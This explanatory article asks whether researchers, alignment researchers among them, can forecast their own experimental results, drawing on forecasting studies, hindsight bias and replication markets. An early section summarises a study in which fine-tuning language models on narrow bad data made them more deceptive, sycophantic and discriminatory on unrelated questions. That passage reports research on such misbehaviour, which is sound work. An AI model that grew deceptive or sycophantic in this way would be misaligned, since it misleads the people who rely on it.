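# Can alignment researchers forecast the outcomes of their own experiments?

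## What a forecast of an experiment is

A forecast of an experiment is a probability or numerical estimate that the forecaster writes down before knowing the result. The practice is older in meteorology than in most laboratory sciences. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) traces it back to at least 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, argued that every weather prediction should include a number. Social scientists adopted it much later. In 2019, three economists, Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt, opened a website to collect forecasts of planned studies (Counts, *Were those experiment results really so predictable?*, 2019).

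Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. They choose one experiment over another because they expect it to show something. A written forecast records that expectation so that colleagues can check it.

### Direction, size and ranking

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran a kind of experiment that is now common in the field. A language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can begin to misbehave on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned (further trained) eight openly available models separately on each of thirteen datasets known to cause this effect, producing 104 altered models. They then asked the original and altered models questions from outside the training subject and counted how often each model showed eight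 kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination.

A researcher can forecast the direction of an effect, such as whether deception will become more or less common after the training. Averaged over the datasets, deception became more common in all eight models, though the increase in one was so small that whether it counts as a rise depends on the threshold.

Another is the effect size, meaning how much a treatment changes the measured outcome. Many fields express it in standard deviations. Domingues and colleagues instead express it as a share of the room that was left for things to get worse. If a model misbehaves in a share *r* of its answers before the training and *r′* after it, then

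shift = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

A model that goes from giving deceptive answers 50 percent of the time to 70 percent has a shift of 0.4, although the difference is only 20 percentage points. A forecaster therefore has to know which of the two numbers the experimenters will report. Averaged over all the behaviors and datasets, the shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Someone who forecast only that misbehavior would rise would have been right about both models but would not have predicted how large either shift was.

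One can also forecast a ranking, such as which of several conditions will come out highest. When Domingues and colleagues ranked models by susceptibility, Ministral-3-14B came first by a wide margin, and Llama-3.3-70B came second with 0.306. A forecaster who expected the order to follow model size would have done badly, because the team found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. Rankings also depend on the measure used. When the team compared their measure with an older one, which counts bad answers to eight open-ended questions, the two measures gave opposite orders for 21 percent of the pairs of datasets.

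Someone can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the others. A forecaster who predicts twice the true size for every effect still ranks them all correctly, and it is possible to get every direction right with no idea of the sizes. Direction is often easy to predict in alignment research, since few people would set up an experiment like this one expecting the bad data to improve the model. When a researcher reports having "predicted the result", how much skill that shows depends heavily on which of these they predicted.

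### Calibration, discrimination and the base rate

A single probability is hard to grade. If a researcher gives a result a 70 percent chance and it doesn't occur, the forecast may still have been good. Poor probability estimates become apparent over many forecasts. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the extreme example of a judge who assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 10,000 independent statements, of which 25 are true.

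That judge lacks calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events an 80 percent chance, 80 percent of them happen. If only 70 percent happen, the forecaster is overconfident. The same idea applies when a forecaster gives a range for a number. The true value should fall outside a 98 percent range 2 percent of the time, but in the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, it typically did so 20 to 50 percent of the time.

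Calibration alone does not make forecasts very useful. Suppose a team runs twenty experiments, each testing whether a certain dataset makes a model markedly more deceptive, and finds this result in six of them. The base rate, the share of comparable experiments in which the result occurred, is 30 percent. The result occurred in one experiment in one group of ten and in five experiments in the other group of ten. Three colleagues made forecasts beforehand.

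| Forecaster | Forecast for the ten experiments with one occurrence | Forecast for the ten experiments with five occurrences | Calibrated? | Tells experiments apart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 30% | Yes | No |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | 1% | 90% | No | Yes |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, because she gave all twenty experiments a 30 percent chance of producing the effect and 30 percent of them did. But her forecasts can't help a team tell which experiments will produce it. She has no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to results that occur than to results that don't. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call such a forecaster a "base rate judge" and compare other forecasters with her. Ben is as well calibrated as Ana, but his forecasts are far more useful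 because they also discriminate. Carla sorts the experiments exactly as Ben does, but her high probabilities are too high and her low ones are too low. Her colleagues may still prefer her forecasts to Ana's once they learn that the effect occurs about half the time when she says 90 percent.

The base rate is easy to find in the example because the twenty experiments are alike and somebody has already counted the results. In real cases, the forecaster often has to decide which past results are comparable. In the experiment by Domingues and colleagues, six of the eight models had an average shift above 0.1, so a forecaster asked about a ninth model might start from 75 percent. But the two models that stayed below 0.1 were also the two newest, so a forecaster who counted only recent models as comparable would start much lower, based on just two cases. Merkle and Hartman point out that a base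 rate also makes much less sense for a set of questions that runs from stock prices to military conflict than for a set about rain. An alignment team has a similarly mixed set if its forecasts cover deception rates, training failures and the accuracy of a monitoring tool.

### Hindsight bias

All of this requires a record of the forecast. Without one, people rely on their memory of what they expected, which hindsight bias distorts. Once people know a result, they tend to believe they would have predicted it.

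The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the original experiment in 1975, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints that paper. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they did not know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group was not told what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. Each of these groups got a different outcome, so three of the four read something false.

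Students who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 percent on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 percent. This was the largest difference in the study. Fischhoff reported 24 outcomes to different groups, across several events, and in every case the group that had read of an outcome rated it more likely than students who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students also judged the evidence differently depending on which outcome they had read. Those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of one detail, that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

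Fischhoff accepted that the students might have been right to adjust, since somebody who learns that the British won has learned something about wars of this kind. His second experiment is stronger evidence because it removed that reason to adjust. He told students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. The shift hardly shrank, to 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome had to guess what other students, who didn't know it, had said. They overestimated how likely those students had thought the outcome was.

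People who have made a forecast can still misremember it once they learn the outcome. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students for the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked the same students to recall the probabilities they had given. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months, a delay about as long as many research projects. The distortion was much weaker for events that had not happened.

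Attempts to repeat the original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of a related 1977 study, with 608 participants and a smaller effect of 0.40 standard deviations. The size of the bias is therefore less certain than the fame of the 1975 paper suggests.

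Even a moderate bias spoils an unrecorded prediction as evidence. DellaVigna told Counts that researchers who present new findings regularly hear from the audience that everybody already knew this, and that in most cases somebody would have said the same about the opposite result. If 80 percent of a research group would say "I expected that" after a positive result, and 80 percent would say it after a negative one, the remark is equally likely either way, so hearing it should not change anybody's opinion of the speaker's foresight.

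Fischhoff argued that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them test their own theories very weakly, and so find little reason to change them. Researchers can make this mistake in print without meaning to deceive anyone. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) notes that hindsight bias may lead a scientist to present a hypothesis formed after the results as though it had come first, and that both the scientist and readers then put too much confidence in the finding.

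### Forecasting one's own experiment

Researchers who forecast their own experiments can influence the outcome, unlike a meteorologist, who knows a lot about the weather but has no influence over it.

Alignment researchers have inside knowledge of their own experiments. They have seen pilot runs and know which parts of the setup are fragile. Such knowledge could have helped forecast a result in the study by Domingues and colleagues, where Qwen3.8-27B barely changed after fine-tuning. The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and in 48 of its 64 layers LoRA did not reach the part that passes information between words. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this may be why the training had so little effect. An engineer who knew the configuration could have forecast a small shift for this reason,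 which an outsider would have missed. However, the team gave this explanation after seeing the result, when explanations look more obvious.

Researchers also have a stake in the result, since a career or research agenda may depend on a favored hypothesis. This can affect both the forecast and the result. Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018), in *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science*, warn that researchers may unwittingly adjust their statistical analysis until the outcome is more pleasant or closer to what they expected. If a forecast comes true because of such adjustments, it is not evidence that the researcher can predict experimental results.

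Researchers can make such adjustments because they decide which experiment to run, how to measure the outcome and when to stop. *Preregistration in diverse contexts* uses the established term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the undisclosed part of this freedom. Two measures of misalignment ranked 21 percent of dataset pairs in opposite orders. A researcher who had forecast the order of one such pair could make the forecast right or wrong by choosing the measure afterwards. Choosing when to stop has a similar effect. Suppose that chance alone produces the hoped-for result in one training run out of five. A researcher who allows up to five runs and stops at the first success will obtain the result with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. A forecast of 65 percent would then look well judged, even if the effect did not exist.

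The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. This limits their control over the study, but they still have a stake in the result and inside knowledge of the work. Nobody can say from first principles whether that knowledge improves their forecasts more than the stake worsens them.

### One person, a group and outsiders

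Reports that "experts predicted the results well" often concern the average of many forecasts, which can be much more accurate than the individual forecasts typically are. Suppose that four colleagues had forecast the average shift for Qwen3-32B, another of the eight models, as 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40. The actual figure was 0.197. The colleagues would have missed by 0.125 on average, but the mean of their forecasts, 0.20, would have been off by only 0.003. Averaging cancels errors only when they are in opposite directions. If every forecast had been 0.15 higher, the mean would have been about 0.15 too high.

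Both patterns appear in the largest collection of such forecasts. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects on the website they had helped found. The average forecast overestimated treatment effects but was still quite predictive of them. Individual forecasters who felt more confident in their forecasts were less accurate.

Pooling different people's forecasts can also hide poor calibration. Suppose two researchers each give an 80 percent probability to each of twenty results. If one is right nineteen times and the other thirteen, their joint record is exactly 80 percent, although the first is underconfident and the second overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore treat calibration as a property of individuals, while conceding that most studies pool people to get enough data.

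Outsiders, people with no part in the experiment, should also be considered separately. They lack the researchers' inside knowledge, but they also have no stake in the result and no control over the experiment. Forecasting websites mostly collect outsiders' forecasts, and a good record among outsiders does not by itself show that the people running an experiment would do as well.

An alignment team might want forecasts to help it choose experiments. If colleagues disagree or are unsure about a result, measuring it may be worthwhile. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes this use for social scientists who look at the forecasts before running a study. The team might also use forecasts to detect overconfidence, especially in a favored hypothesis, by comparing its supporters' forecasts with the results.

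## How well researchers predict the size of treatment effects

Economists choosing between two bonuses, or planning a study of them, need to predict how much harder each bonus will make people work, not only whether it will. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested how well academics can make such predictions. They compared forecasts by 1,435 people with the results of fifteen treatments in one experiment, and reported the accuracy of both individual forecasts and the average forecast.

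### The button-pressing experiment

In May 2015, DellaVigna and Pope recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker received a dollar for taking part. Workers pressed the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes and scored a point for each completed pair. The final sample had 9,861 workers, about 550 in each of eighteen treatments, which differed in little more than one paragraph of the instructions. In one treatment, workers earned an extra cent for every 100 points. In another, the cent went to the Red Cross. A few treatments attached no money to the score and instead asked workers to try as hard as they could, or promised to show them how their score compared with others'.

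Forecasters saw the results of three treatments before making their predictions. Workers had averaged 1,521 points when their score did not affect their pay, 2,029 when they earned 1 cent per 100 points, and 2,175 when they earned 10 cents. The survey also gave the wording of the treatments, and forecasters could try the task themselves. They then used a slider from 1,000 to 2,500 points to predict the average score in each of the other fifteen treatments. The experiment was already over, so to prevent leaks, DellaVigna and Pope did not look at those fifteen results until the academics had answered.

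They invited 314 academics, including behavioral economists, other economists and psychologists. The 208 who gave a complete set of forecasts are the study's "experts". The comparison groups were 147 PhD students in economics, 158 undergraduates who had taken at least an introductory economics class, 160 MBA students and 762 MTurk workers.

Forecasters had a financial reason to be accurate. DellaVigna and Pope promised to draw five academics and students at random and pay each $1,000 minus their mean squared error divided by 200. Someone who was off by 100 points on every treatment would get $950, and someone off by 300 would get $550. Under this rule, forecasters do best by stating the average they expect, whereas a prize for the five most accurate could have tempted them to gamble on extreme numbers. MTurk workers had a similar rule with smaller prizes.

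DellaVigna and Pope measured accuracy mainly by the absolute error, the distance in points between a forecast and the actual average score. They also calculated a rank-order correlation, which is 1 when the forecasts and the results are in the same order and around 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

### What the experts got right and wrong

The average of the experts' forecasts missed the result by about 93 points per treatment, or 5 percent of the average score of 1,941. Its correlation with the results was 0.77. Individual experts missed by 169 points on average, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96 percent of them.

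Random guesses between 1,000 and 2,500 would have missed by 416 points, so the typical expert clearly knew something. The published figures also allow a comparison with a simpler forecast, which averages the three scores that everyone saw and uses the result, 1,908, for all fifteen treatments. This forecast would have missed by only 129 points, less than the typical expert. The experts had some ability to rank the treatments, since their individual rank-order correlation averaged 0.42. But their errors about size were so large that most of them would have had a lower absolute error if they had entered 1,908 every time.

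The average forecast was very close for some treatments and far off for others.

| Treatment | Actual average score | Experts' average forecast | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | 1,657 | −226 |
| 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,136 | 1,955 | −181 |
| 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,188 | 2,007 | −181 |
| 40 cents regardless of score, as a thank-you | 1,602 | 1,709 | +107 |
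| 10 cents per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,918 | 1,997 | +79 |
| Request to try as hard as possible | 1,740 | 1,757 | +17 |
| 1 cent per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,907 | 1,894 | −13 |

The experts' largest error was about very low pay. They expected workers paid a cent per 1,000 points to score only 136 points more than unpaid workers, but the difference was 362. Behavioral economists have argued that a token payment can displace people's willingness to work for its own sake, an effect they call crowding out, and the experts seem to have had this in mind.

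The economists also overestimated other psychological effects. They expected the 40-cent gift to add 188 points, but it added 81. They expected workers who waited two weeks for their bonus to score 96 points less than workers who got it within a day, but the difference was 25. They expected a tenfold increase in the donation to the Red Cross to add 103 points, but it added 11. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), a reanalysis of these forecasts, found that the economists had overestimated the impact of every psychological phenomenon in the comparison. After a correction for multiple tests, the overestimate was statistically significant for three of them: crowding out, the effect of delay, and social preferences such as generosity.

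In one case, the average forecast had the wrong sign. For every 100 points workers scored, one treatment offered a 1 percent chance of winning a dollar and another offered a 50 percent chance of winning 2 cents, so the expected payment was the same. The experts predicted that workers would score slightly higher, by 26 points, with the 1 percent chance, but they scored 81 points lower.

The experts underestimated the overall effect of the treatments. They forecast an average gain of 379 points over unpaid workers, and the actual gain was 420. But they overestimated many of the differences that researchers in their own field study. So whether researchers "overestimate effects" depends on which two conditions are compared.

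### Why the average beats most of the people in it

DellaVigna and Pope use a simple model to explain the gap in accuracy between the average forecast and individual forecasts. A forecast can be wrong because all forecasters make the same error about the treatment, because the forecaster tends to guess high or low on everything, or because of random error in that one forecast. Averaging tends to cancel only the last two kinds of error, because they differ from person to person.

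Suppose three experts forecast two of the treatments, and each expert makes the same personal error both times. One is 150 points too high, one is 40 too low and one is 110 too low, so the personal errors add up to zero. The shared errors are the real ones from the study, 13 points too low for the small donation and 226 too low for the very low pay.

| | 1 cent per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1 cent per 1,000 points to the worker |
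|---|---|---|
| First expert's forecast | 2,044 | 1,807 |
| Second expert's forecast | 1,854 | 1,617 |
| Third expert's forecast | 1,784 | 1,547 |
| Average forecast | 1,894 | 1,657 |
| Actual score | 1,907 | 1,883 |
| Typical individual error | 104 | 226 |
| Error of the average | 13 | 226 |

Averaging removes almost all of the error for the donation but none for the very low pay, because all three experts' forecasts for the pay are too low. The real forecasts follow the same pattern, with 4 percent of the 208 experts beating the average on the small donation and 44 percent beating it on the very low pay. Across all the treatments, 38 percent of individual forecasts were closer to the actual result than the average forecast was. The average still beat nearly every expert over the full set because different experts did well on different treatments.

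The model also shows how many forecasters a team needs. If *N* people forecast and their personal errors are independent, then

mean squared error of the average = shared part + (individual part / *N*).

The experts' squared error has a shared part of about 12,600 and an individual part of about 37,200. The total is 49,800 for one expert, about 20,000 for the average of five, and about 14,500 for the average of twenty. Averaging five experts therefore achieves four-fifths of the reduction in squared error that averaging can provide, and averaging twenty achieves 95 percent. DellaVigna and Pope got almost exactly these values when they repeatedly drew random groups of five and twenty from their experts. The average of five had an absolute error of 114 points, and the average of twenty had one of 99.

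Adding more experts would not remove the shared error, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 112 points. When DellaVigna and Pope fitted the model to their data, the experts had smaller personal errors than the non-experts but larger shared ones. They suggest that experts may share an error because they misread the literature in the same way. An alignment team whose members have read the same papers and work on the same agenda probably has this problem too. A sixth forecast from inside the team would add little, but one from somebody with a different background could add more.

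### Who forecasts better

If some experts forecast much better than others, a team could ask only those few instead of averaging many forecasts. DellaVigna and Pope tested whether academic rank, citations, field or experience predicted greater accuracy, and none did. Full professors missed by about 16 points more than assistant professors, and associate professors by about 24 more, though neither difference was significant after controlling for citations and field. Experts with more citations were slightly less accurate, and behavioral economists did no better than other economists.

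The most direct test of subject knowledge compared each expert's forecasts for treatments on topics they had written about with their forecasts for the rest. Experts who had written a paper on charitable giving, for example, were no more accurate on the charity treatments, and the estimate was precise enough to exclude an improvement of 8 points or more. Experience with MTurk didn't help either. The fifteen most-cited academics did no better than the others and PhD students did no worse, although the experts had expected both differences.

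Experts as a group did have an advantage over non-experts, but only in forecasting levels.

| Group | Typical individual error | Error of the group's average | Individual rank-order correlation | Rank-order correlation of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 169 | 93 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| PhD students | 171 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
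| MTurk workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

MTurk workers' forecasts were off by about 100 points more than experts' forecasts, but individual workers ranked the treatments as well as individual experts did, and the workers' average forecast put the treatments in almost the right order. Most of the workers' error came from misjudging the overall level of the scores. A quarter of them forecast an average across the fifteen treatments that was at least 200 points too low, which almost no expert did. Either group could therefore have helped someone who only wanted to know which of several treatments would work best. The experts' forecasts would have been safer for planning a sample size, because that depends on the effect size.

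A more recent study in Germany found a similar gap in levels. Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, asked 127 economics professors and a representative sample of adults to forecast a survey experiment on school spending. Among people who had received no information about current spending, 77 percent wanted it to rise. On average, the professors forecast 65 percent and the public 47 percent. Before forecasting, some members of the public learned that 78 percent had wanted an increase in a similar survey in 2019. That figure was almost exactly right, but learning it raised their average forecast only to 53 percent. Specializing in the economics of education made little difference to the professors' accuracy.

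Forecasters' accuracy on one treatment predicted their accuracy on the other fourteen better than their credentials did. That treatment paid 4 cents per 100 points, so forecasters could estimate its result from the three scores they had seen. Being 100 points more accurate on it went with being about 10 points more accurate on the others for experts, 24 for students and 31 for MTurk workers. DellaVigna and Pope combined this measure with other information, such as confidence and time spent, to pick out the fifth of MTurk workers they expected to be most accurate. The average of that group's forecasts missed by 73 points, less than the average of the experts' forecasts did.

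### A hundred projects

One button-pressing task is a narrow basis for conclusions about researchers in general. The Social Science Prediction Platform, the forecasting website that DellaVigna and Vivalt lead, covers a much wider range of studies. According to its newsletters, in 2024 it was collecting forecasts on training and cash for refugees in Kenya, ways to save household water in Andalusia, and contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

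DellaVigna and Vivalt analyzed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and results were available for 66 of the projects. Vivalt (2025) reported 1,482 key questions. Effects on water use and wages have different units, so comparing them requires a common scale. For its leaderboard, the Social Science Prediction Platform divides each error by the standard deviation of the outcome at baseline. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, forecasting a 6-point gain when the actual gain is 3 points gives an error of 0.2.

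The average forecast was informative but too high. For one study listed among the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Example uses*, experts forecast that the treatment would notably increase parents' investment in their children, but the study found no evidence of an increase.

DellaVigna and Vivalt propose to correct the average by moving every forecast partway toward a more modest value, called shrinking, and by giving more weight to people with a good record. How far to shrink depends on how forecasts of similar experiments have compared with the results. The experts in the button-pressing study slightly underestimated the overall gain from the treatments, so halving their forecasts would have made them much less accurate.

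Earlier studies of the same treatment can suggest a modest value, but they are not very precise either. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is mainly about forecasts by language models, but it also tests predictions based on other studies, using Vivalt's collection of 635 evaluations of development programs. She left out one study at a time and predicted its result from the others that had tested the same kind of program on the same outcome. These predictions were off by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, with a median of 0.09. Some of the error in human forecasts therefore comes from variation in results between places and populations, which even a careful reader of the literature could not have known.

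The larger collection's results on expertise match those of the button-pressing study. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in a project's field did not improve accuracy. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* describes forecasts for a trial with null results as far too optimistic. Telling forecasters about a pilot did not change this, and self-declared experts were especially resistant to information that the treatment was ineffective. Specialists may know more about why a treatment should work than about how often such treatments fail, which would explain why their knowledge improves their forecasts so little.

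Accuracy carried over from one study to another, and DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of "superforecasters" who did consistently well. They also found that a panel of motivated repeat forecasters was more accurate than other users, but repeat forecasters in general were not, so practice alone was apparently not enough. Panelists were paid, but they had also applied or accepted an invitation to join, so their accuracy may be due to the kind of people who joined rather than the payment. Experiments on payment have had mixed results. Grewenig and colleagues found that the prospect of an extra euro made the public more accurate, whereas DellaVigna and Pope found no improvement when they raised the reward for MTurk workers.

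The two studies found different relationships between confidence and accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope asked forecasters how many of their fifteen forecasts would be within 100 points of the result. Students who expected five more hits than others missed by about 25 points less, and for MTurk workers the difference was 44 points. Among experts it was small and not statistically significant. On the platform, more confident forecasts were less accurate. Vivalt attributes this to particular forecasters who were overconfident, whom the data can identify because the platform tracks the same people across studies. The questions also differed. DellaVigna and Pope's forecasters had one familiar scale and three known results to judge themselves by, while a platform user may face an unfamiliar outcome in a country they have never visited. Confidence may then mainly show that the person hasn't noticed how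 hard the question is. An alignment team that gives extra weight to its most confident member, without checking that person's record, could easily make its average forecast less accurate.

### Where forecasts failed

Researchers' forecasts look much less accurate in some large field experiments. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a massive field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time, in one large sample and with the same outcome. The shared sample and outcome should make this a good setting for forecasts.

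In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2021) worked with an American fitness chain to test 54 four-week digital programs that encouraged exercise among 61,293 of its members. Thirty scientists from fifteen universities, working in small teams, designed the programs. Forty-five percent of the programs significantly increased weekly gym visits, by between 9 and 27 percent. The best one gave members a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8 percent of the programs had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended.

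The team also collected forecasts from people with no stake in the programs. According to Ventura Breeze's *Physical activity*, more than 300 experts in the field picked the programs they thought would increase exercise most, but their picks did not match the programs that produced the most gym visits. Milkman and colleagues conclude that the forecasts did not predict which programs would be most effective.

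Picking the winner is a stricter test than most of those in the button-pressing study, and the average expert forecast would have failed it there too. The experts ranked the payment of 4 cents per 100 points first and the 80-cent bonus for reaching 2,000 points second, but the bonus produced the highest score. The mistake would have been small, since the 4-cent treatment scored only 56 points less. A fair comparison would therefore also include how many extra gym visits the experts' favorite programs produced.

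The gym programs were probably also harder to tell apart. In the button-pressing experiment, incentives ranged from a polite request to 80 cents, and the fifteen average scores had a standard deviation of 161 points. Each average had a standard error, or typical chance variation, of about 27 points. A forecaster who knew every treatment's true effect would have reached a correlation of about 0.99 with the results, so chance explains very little of the experts' shortfall. The gym programs all came from scientists who hoped they would work, and most of the significant effects must have been fairly similar in size. The groups had at least 455 people each and more than 1,000 on average, according to Shaywitz (2022) in *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don’t Fall Into The Cynicism Trap*. Even so, the evidence on the separate programs was mixed, as the blog post *Social experiments and the often-neglected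 role of theory* (2023) notes.

Statisticians can calculate how much this matters. If the true effects vary with variance *T*, and chance adds variance *V* to each measured effect, then

highest achievable correlation = √(*T* / (*T* + *V*)).

When the true differences between treatments are as large as the chance variation, a perfect forecaster reaches a correlation of 0.71. When the standard deviation of the true differences is half that of the chance variation, the limit is 0.45, and the treatment that scores highest will often not be the best one. The error that remains even for a perfect forecaster, because repeated runs of one experiment differ, is called a noise floor. An alignment team that compares ten variants of one training method, with two runs of each, may face this problem. It could then blame its forecasters for failing to predict a ranking that would change if it reran the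 experiment.

Behavioral scientists have overestimated how much text-message reminders increase vaccination. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes a megastudy that tested 22 reminders on 689,693 pharmacy customers. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* compares behavioral scientists' forecasts with the results of a study of messages like these. The scientists expected the average message to lead to 4.5 additional vaccinations per hundred people, but the study found 2.1. They significantly overestimated every treatment, and noise cannot explain errors that all go in the same direction. Even the most experienced scientists were too high by 2.2 percentage points, about as much as the average message's actual effect.

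Behavioral scientists shared this error, so asking more of them would not have removed it. One known result from the same setting might have helped, as the three benchmark scores probably did in the button-pressing study. The error can also lead researchers to recruit too few people, because the sample an experiment needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect size. Researchers who planned a vaccination study around a gain of 4.5 per hundred would recruit little more than a fifth of the people they needed to detect a gain of 2.1.

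## How well researchers predict whether findings replicate

In the studies of gym visits and vaccinations, forecasters predicted which treatment would work best and how large its effect would be. In another group of studies, forecasters predict whether a published finding will appear again in a replication, which is a rerun of the study by other researchers. Researchers usually count a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Since 2012, several teams have collected forecasts of replications, and in most of these projects forecasters could also bet on the results in a prediction market.

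### How a replication market works

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on 44 studies in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which repeated work from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. Participants first estimated in a survey how likely each finding was to replicate. Each then received $100 to buy and sell contracts, one for each study, that paid $1 if the finding replicated and nothing if it did not. People helping to run a replication could not bet on it. The markets ran in two rounds of two weeks each, with 47 active traders in the first and 45 in the second.

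A contract's price works as a forecast because traders can expect to profit when it differs from their own estimates. Someone who thinks a finding has a 70 percent chance of replicating expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, so they expect to profit by buying at 50 cents or selling at 80. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until few traders expect to profit from moving it further. However, the price only approximates the group's probability. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* notes that traders differ in how much risk they accept and how much money they have to bet.

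With a few dozen traders, a buyer might wait a long time for a seller. The markets therefore used an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and sets the price by a formula. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research…*, Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) give the formula. Their contracts paid 100 points, and the price was

price = 100 × e^(*s*/*b*) / (e^(*s*/*b*) + 1),

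where *s* is the number of contracts that the program has sold so far, minus those it has bought back, and *b* sets how slowly the price moves. They used *b* = 50. At the start *s* is zero and the price is 50. A trader who believes in a 70 percent chance should buy 42 contracts, which brings the price to about 70 and costs about 2,530 of the 10,000 points that each trader had. If the trader turns out to be right, the contracts pay 4,200 points. A forty-third contract would cost slightly more than the 70 points it is worth to this trader.

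### Hit rates and base rates

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the four main projects. One was the psychology project. Colin Camerer and colleagues led two others, on economics experiments (2016) and on social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (2018). In the fourth, Many Labs 2, many laboratories repeated the same psychology findings with large samples and a stricter threshold for success. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) has since added another market, on classic studies of social psychology and decision making.

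All of them treat a closing price above 50 percent as a forecast of success and a price below it as a forecast of failure. The last column of the table shows how often someone would have been right if they knew only whether most findings in the project replicated and predicted that outcome for every finding.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Base rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
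| Psychology journals | 40 | 15 (38%) | 28 (70%) | 23 (58%) | 25 (63%) |
| Economics journals | 18 | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) | 11 (61%) |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 (62%) | 18 (86%) | 18 (86%) | 13 (62%) |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 11 (46%) | 18 (75%) | 16 (67%) | 13 (54%) |
| These four together | 103 | 50 (49%) | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) | 62 (60%) |
| Classic studies (2026) | 28 | 16 (57%) | 18 (64%) | 18 (64%) | 16 (57%) |

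The psychology row leaves out one finding that had no survey data. Counting that finding, the market was right on 29 of 41 findings, the figure Dreber and colleagues report.

Across the first four projects, the markets were right on 13 more findings than predictions based on the base rates alone would have been. Most of that advantage came from *Nature* and *Science* papers and Many Labs 2. The markets had no advantage in economics, and the newest market had an advantage of only two findings. The comparison is a little unfair to the traders, since nobody knew these base rates beforehand, but a hit rate means little without a base rate to compare it with. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) puts the success rate of replications in social psychology at 25 percent, so anyone who always bet on failure there would be right 75 percent of the time, slightly more often than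 the pooled markets were.

The markets were much more reliable when the final price was low. Of the 31 findings with a final price below 50 percent, only three replicated. Of the 72 at 50 percent or higher, 25 failed to replicate. Gordon and colleagues think some of those 25 may be real effects that the replications missed, because the samples in the psychology and economics projects were too small to detect effects much weaker than the originals.

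Prices were also too high on average. Dreber and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

probability of replication = 0.995 × price − 0.167.

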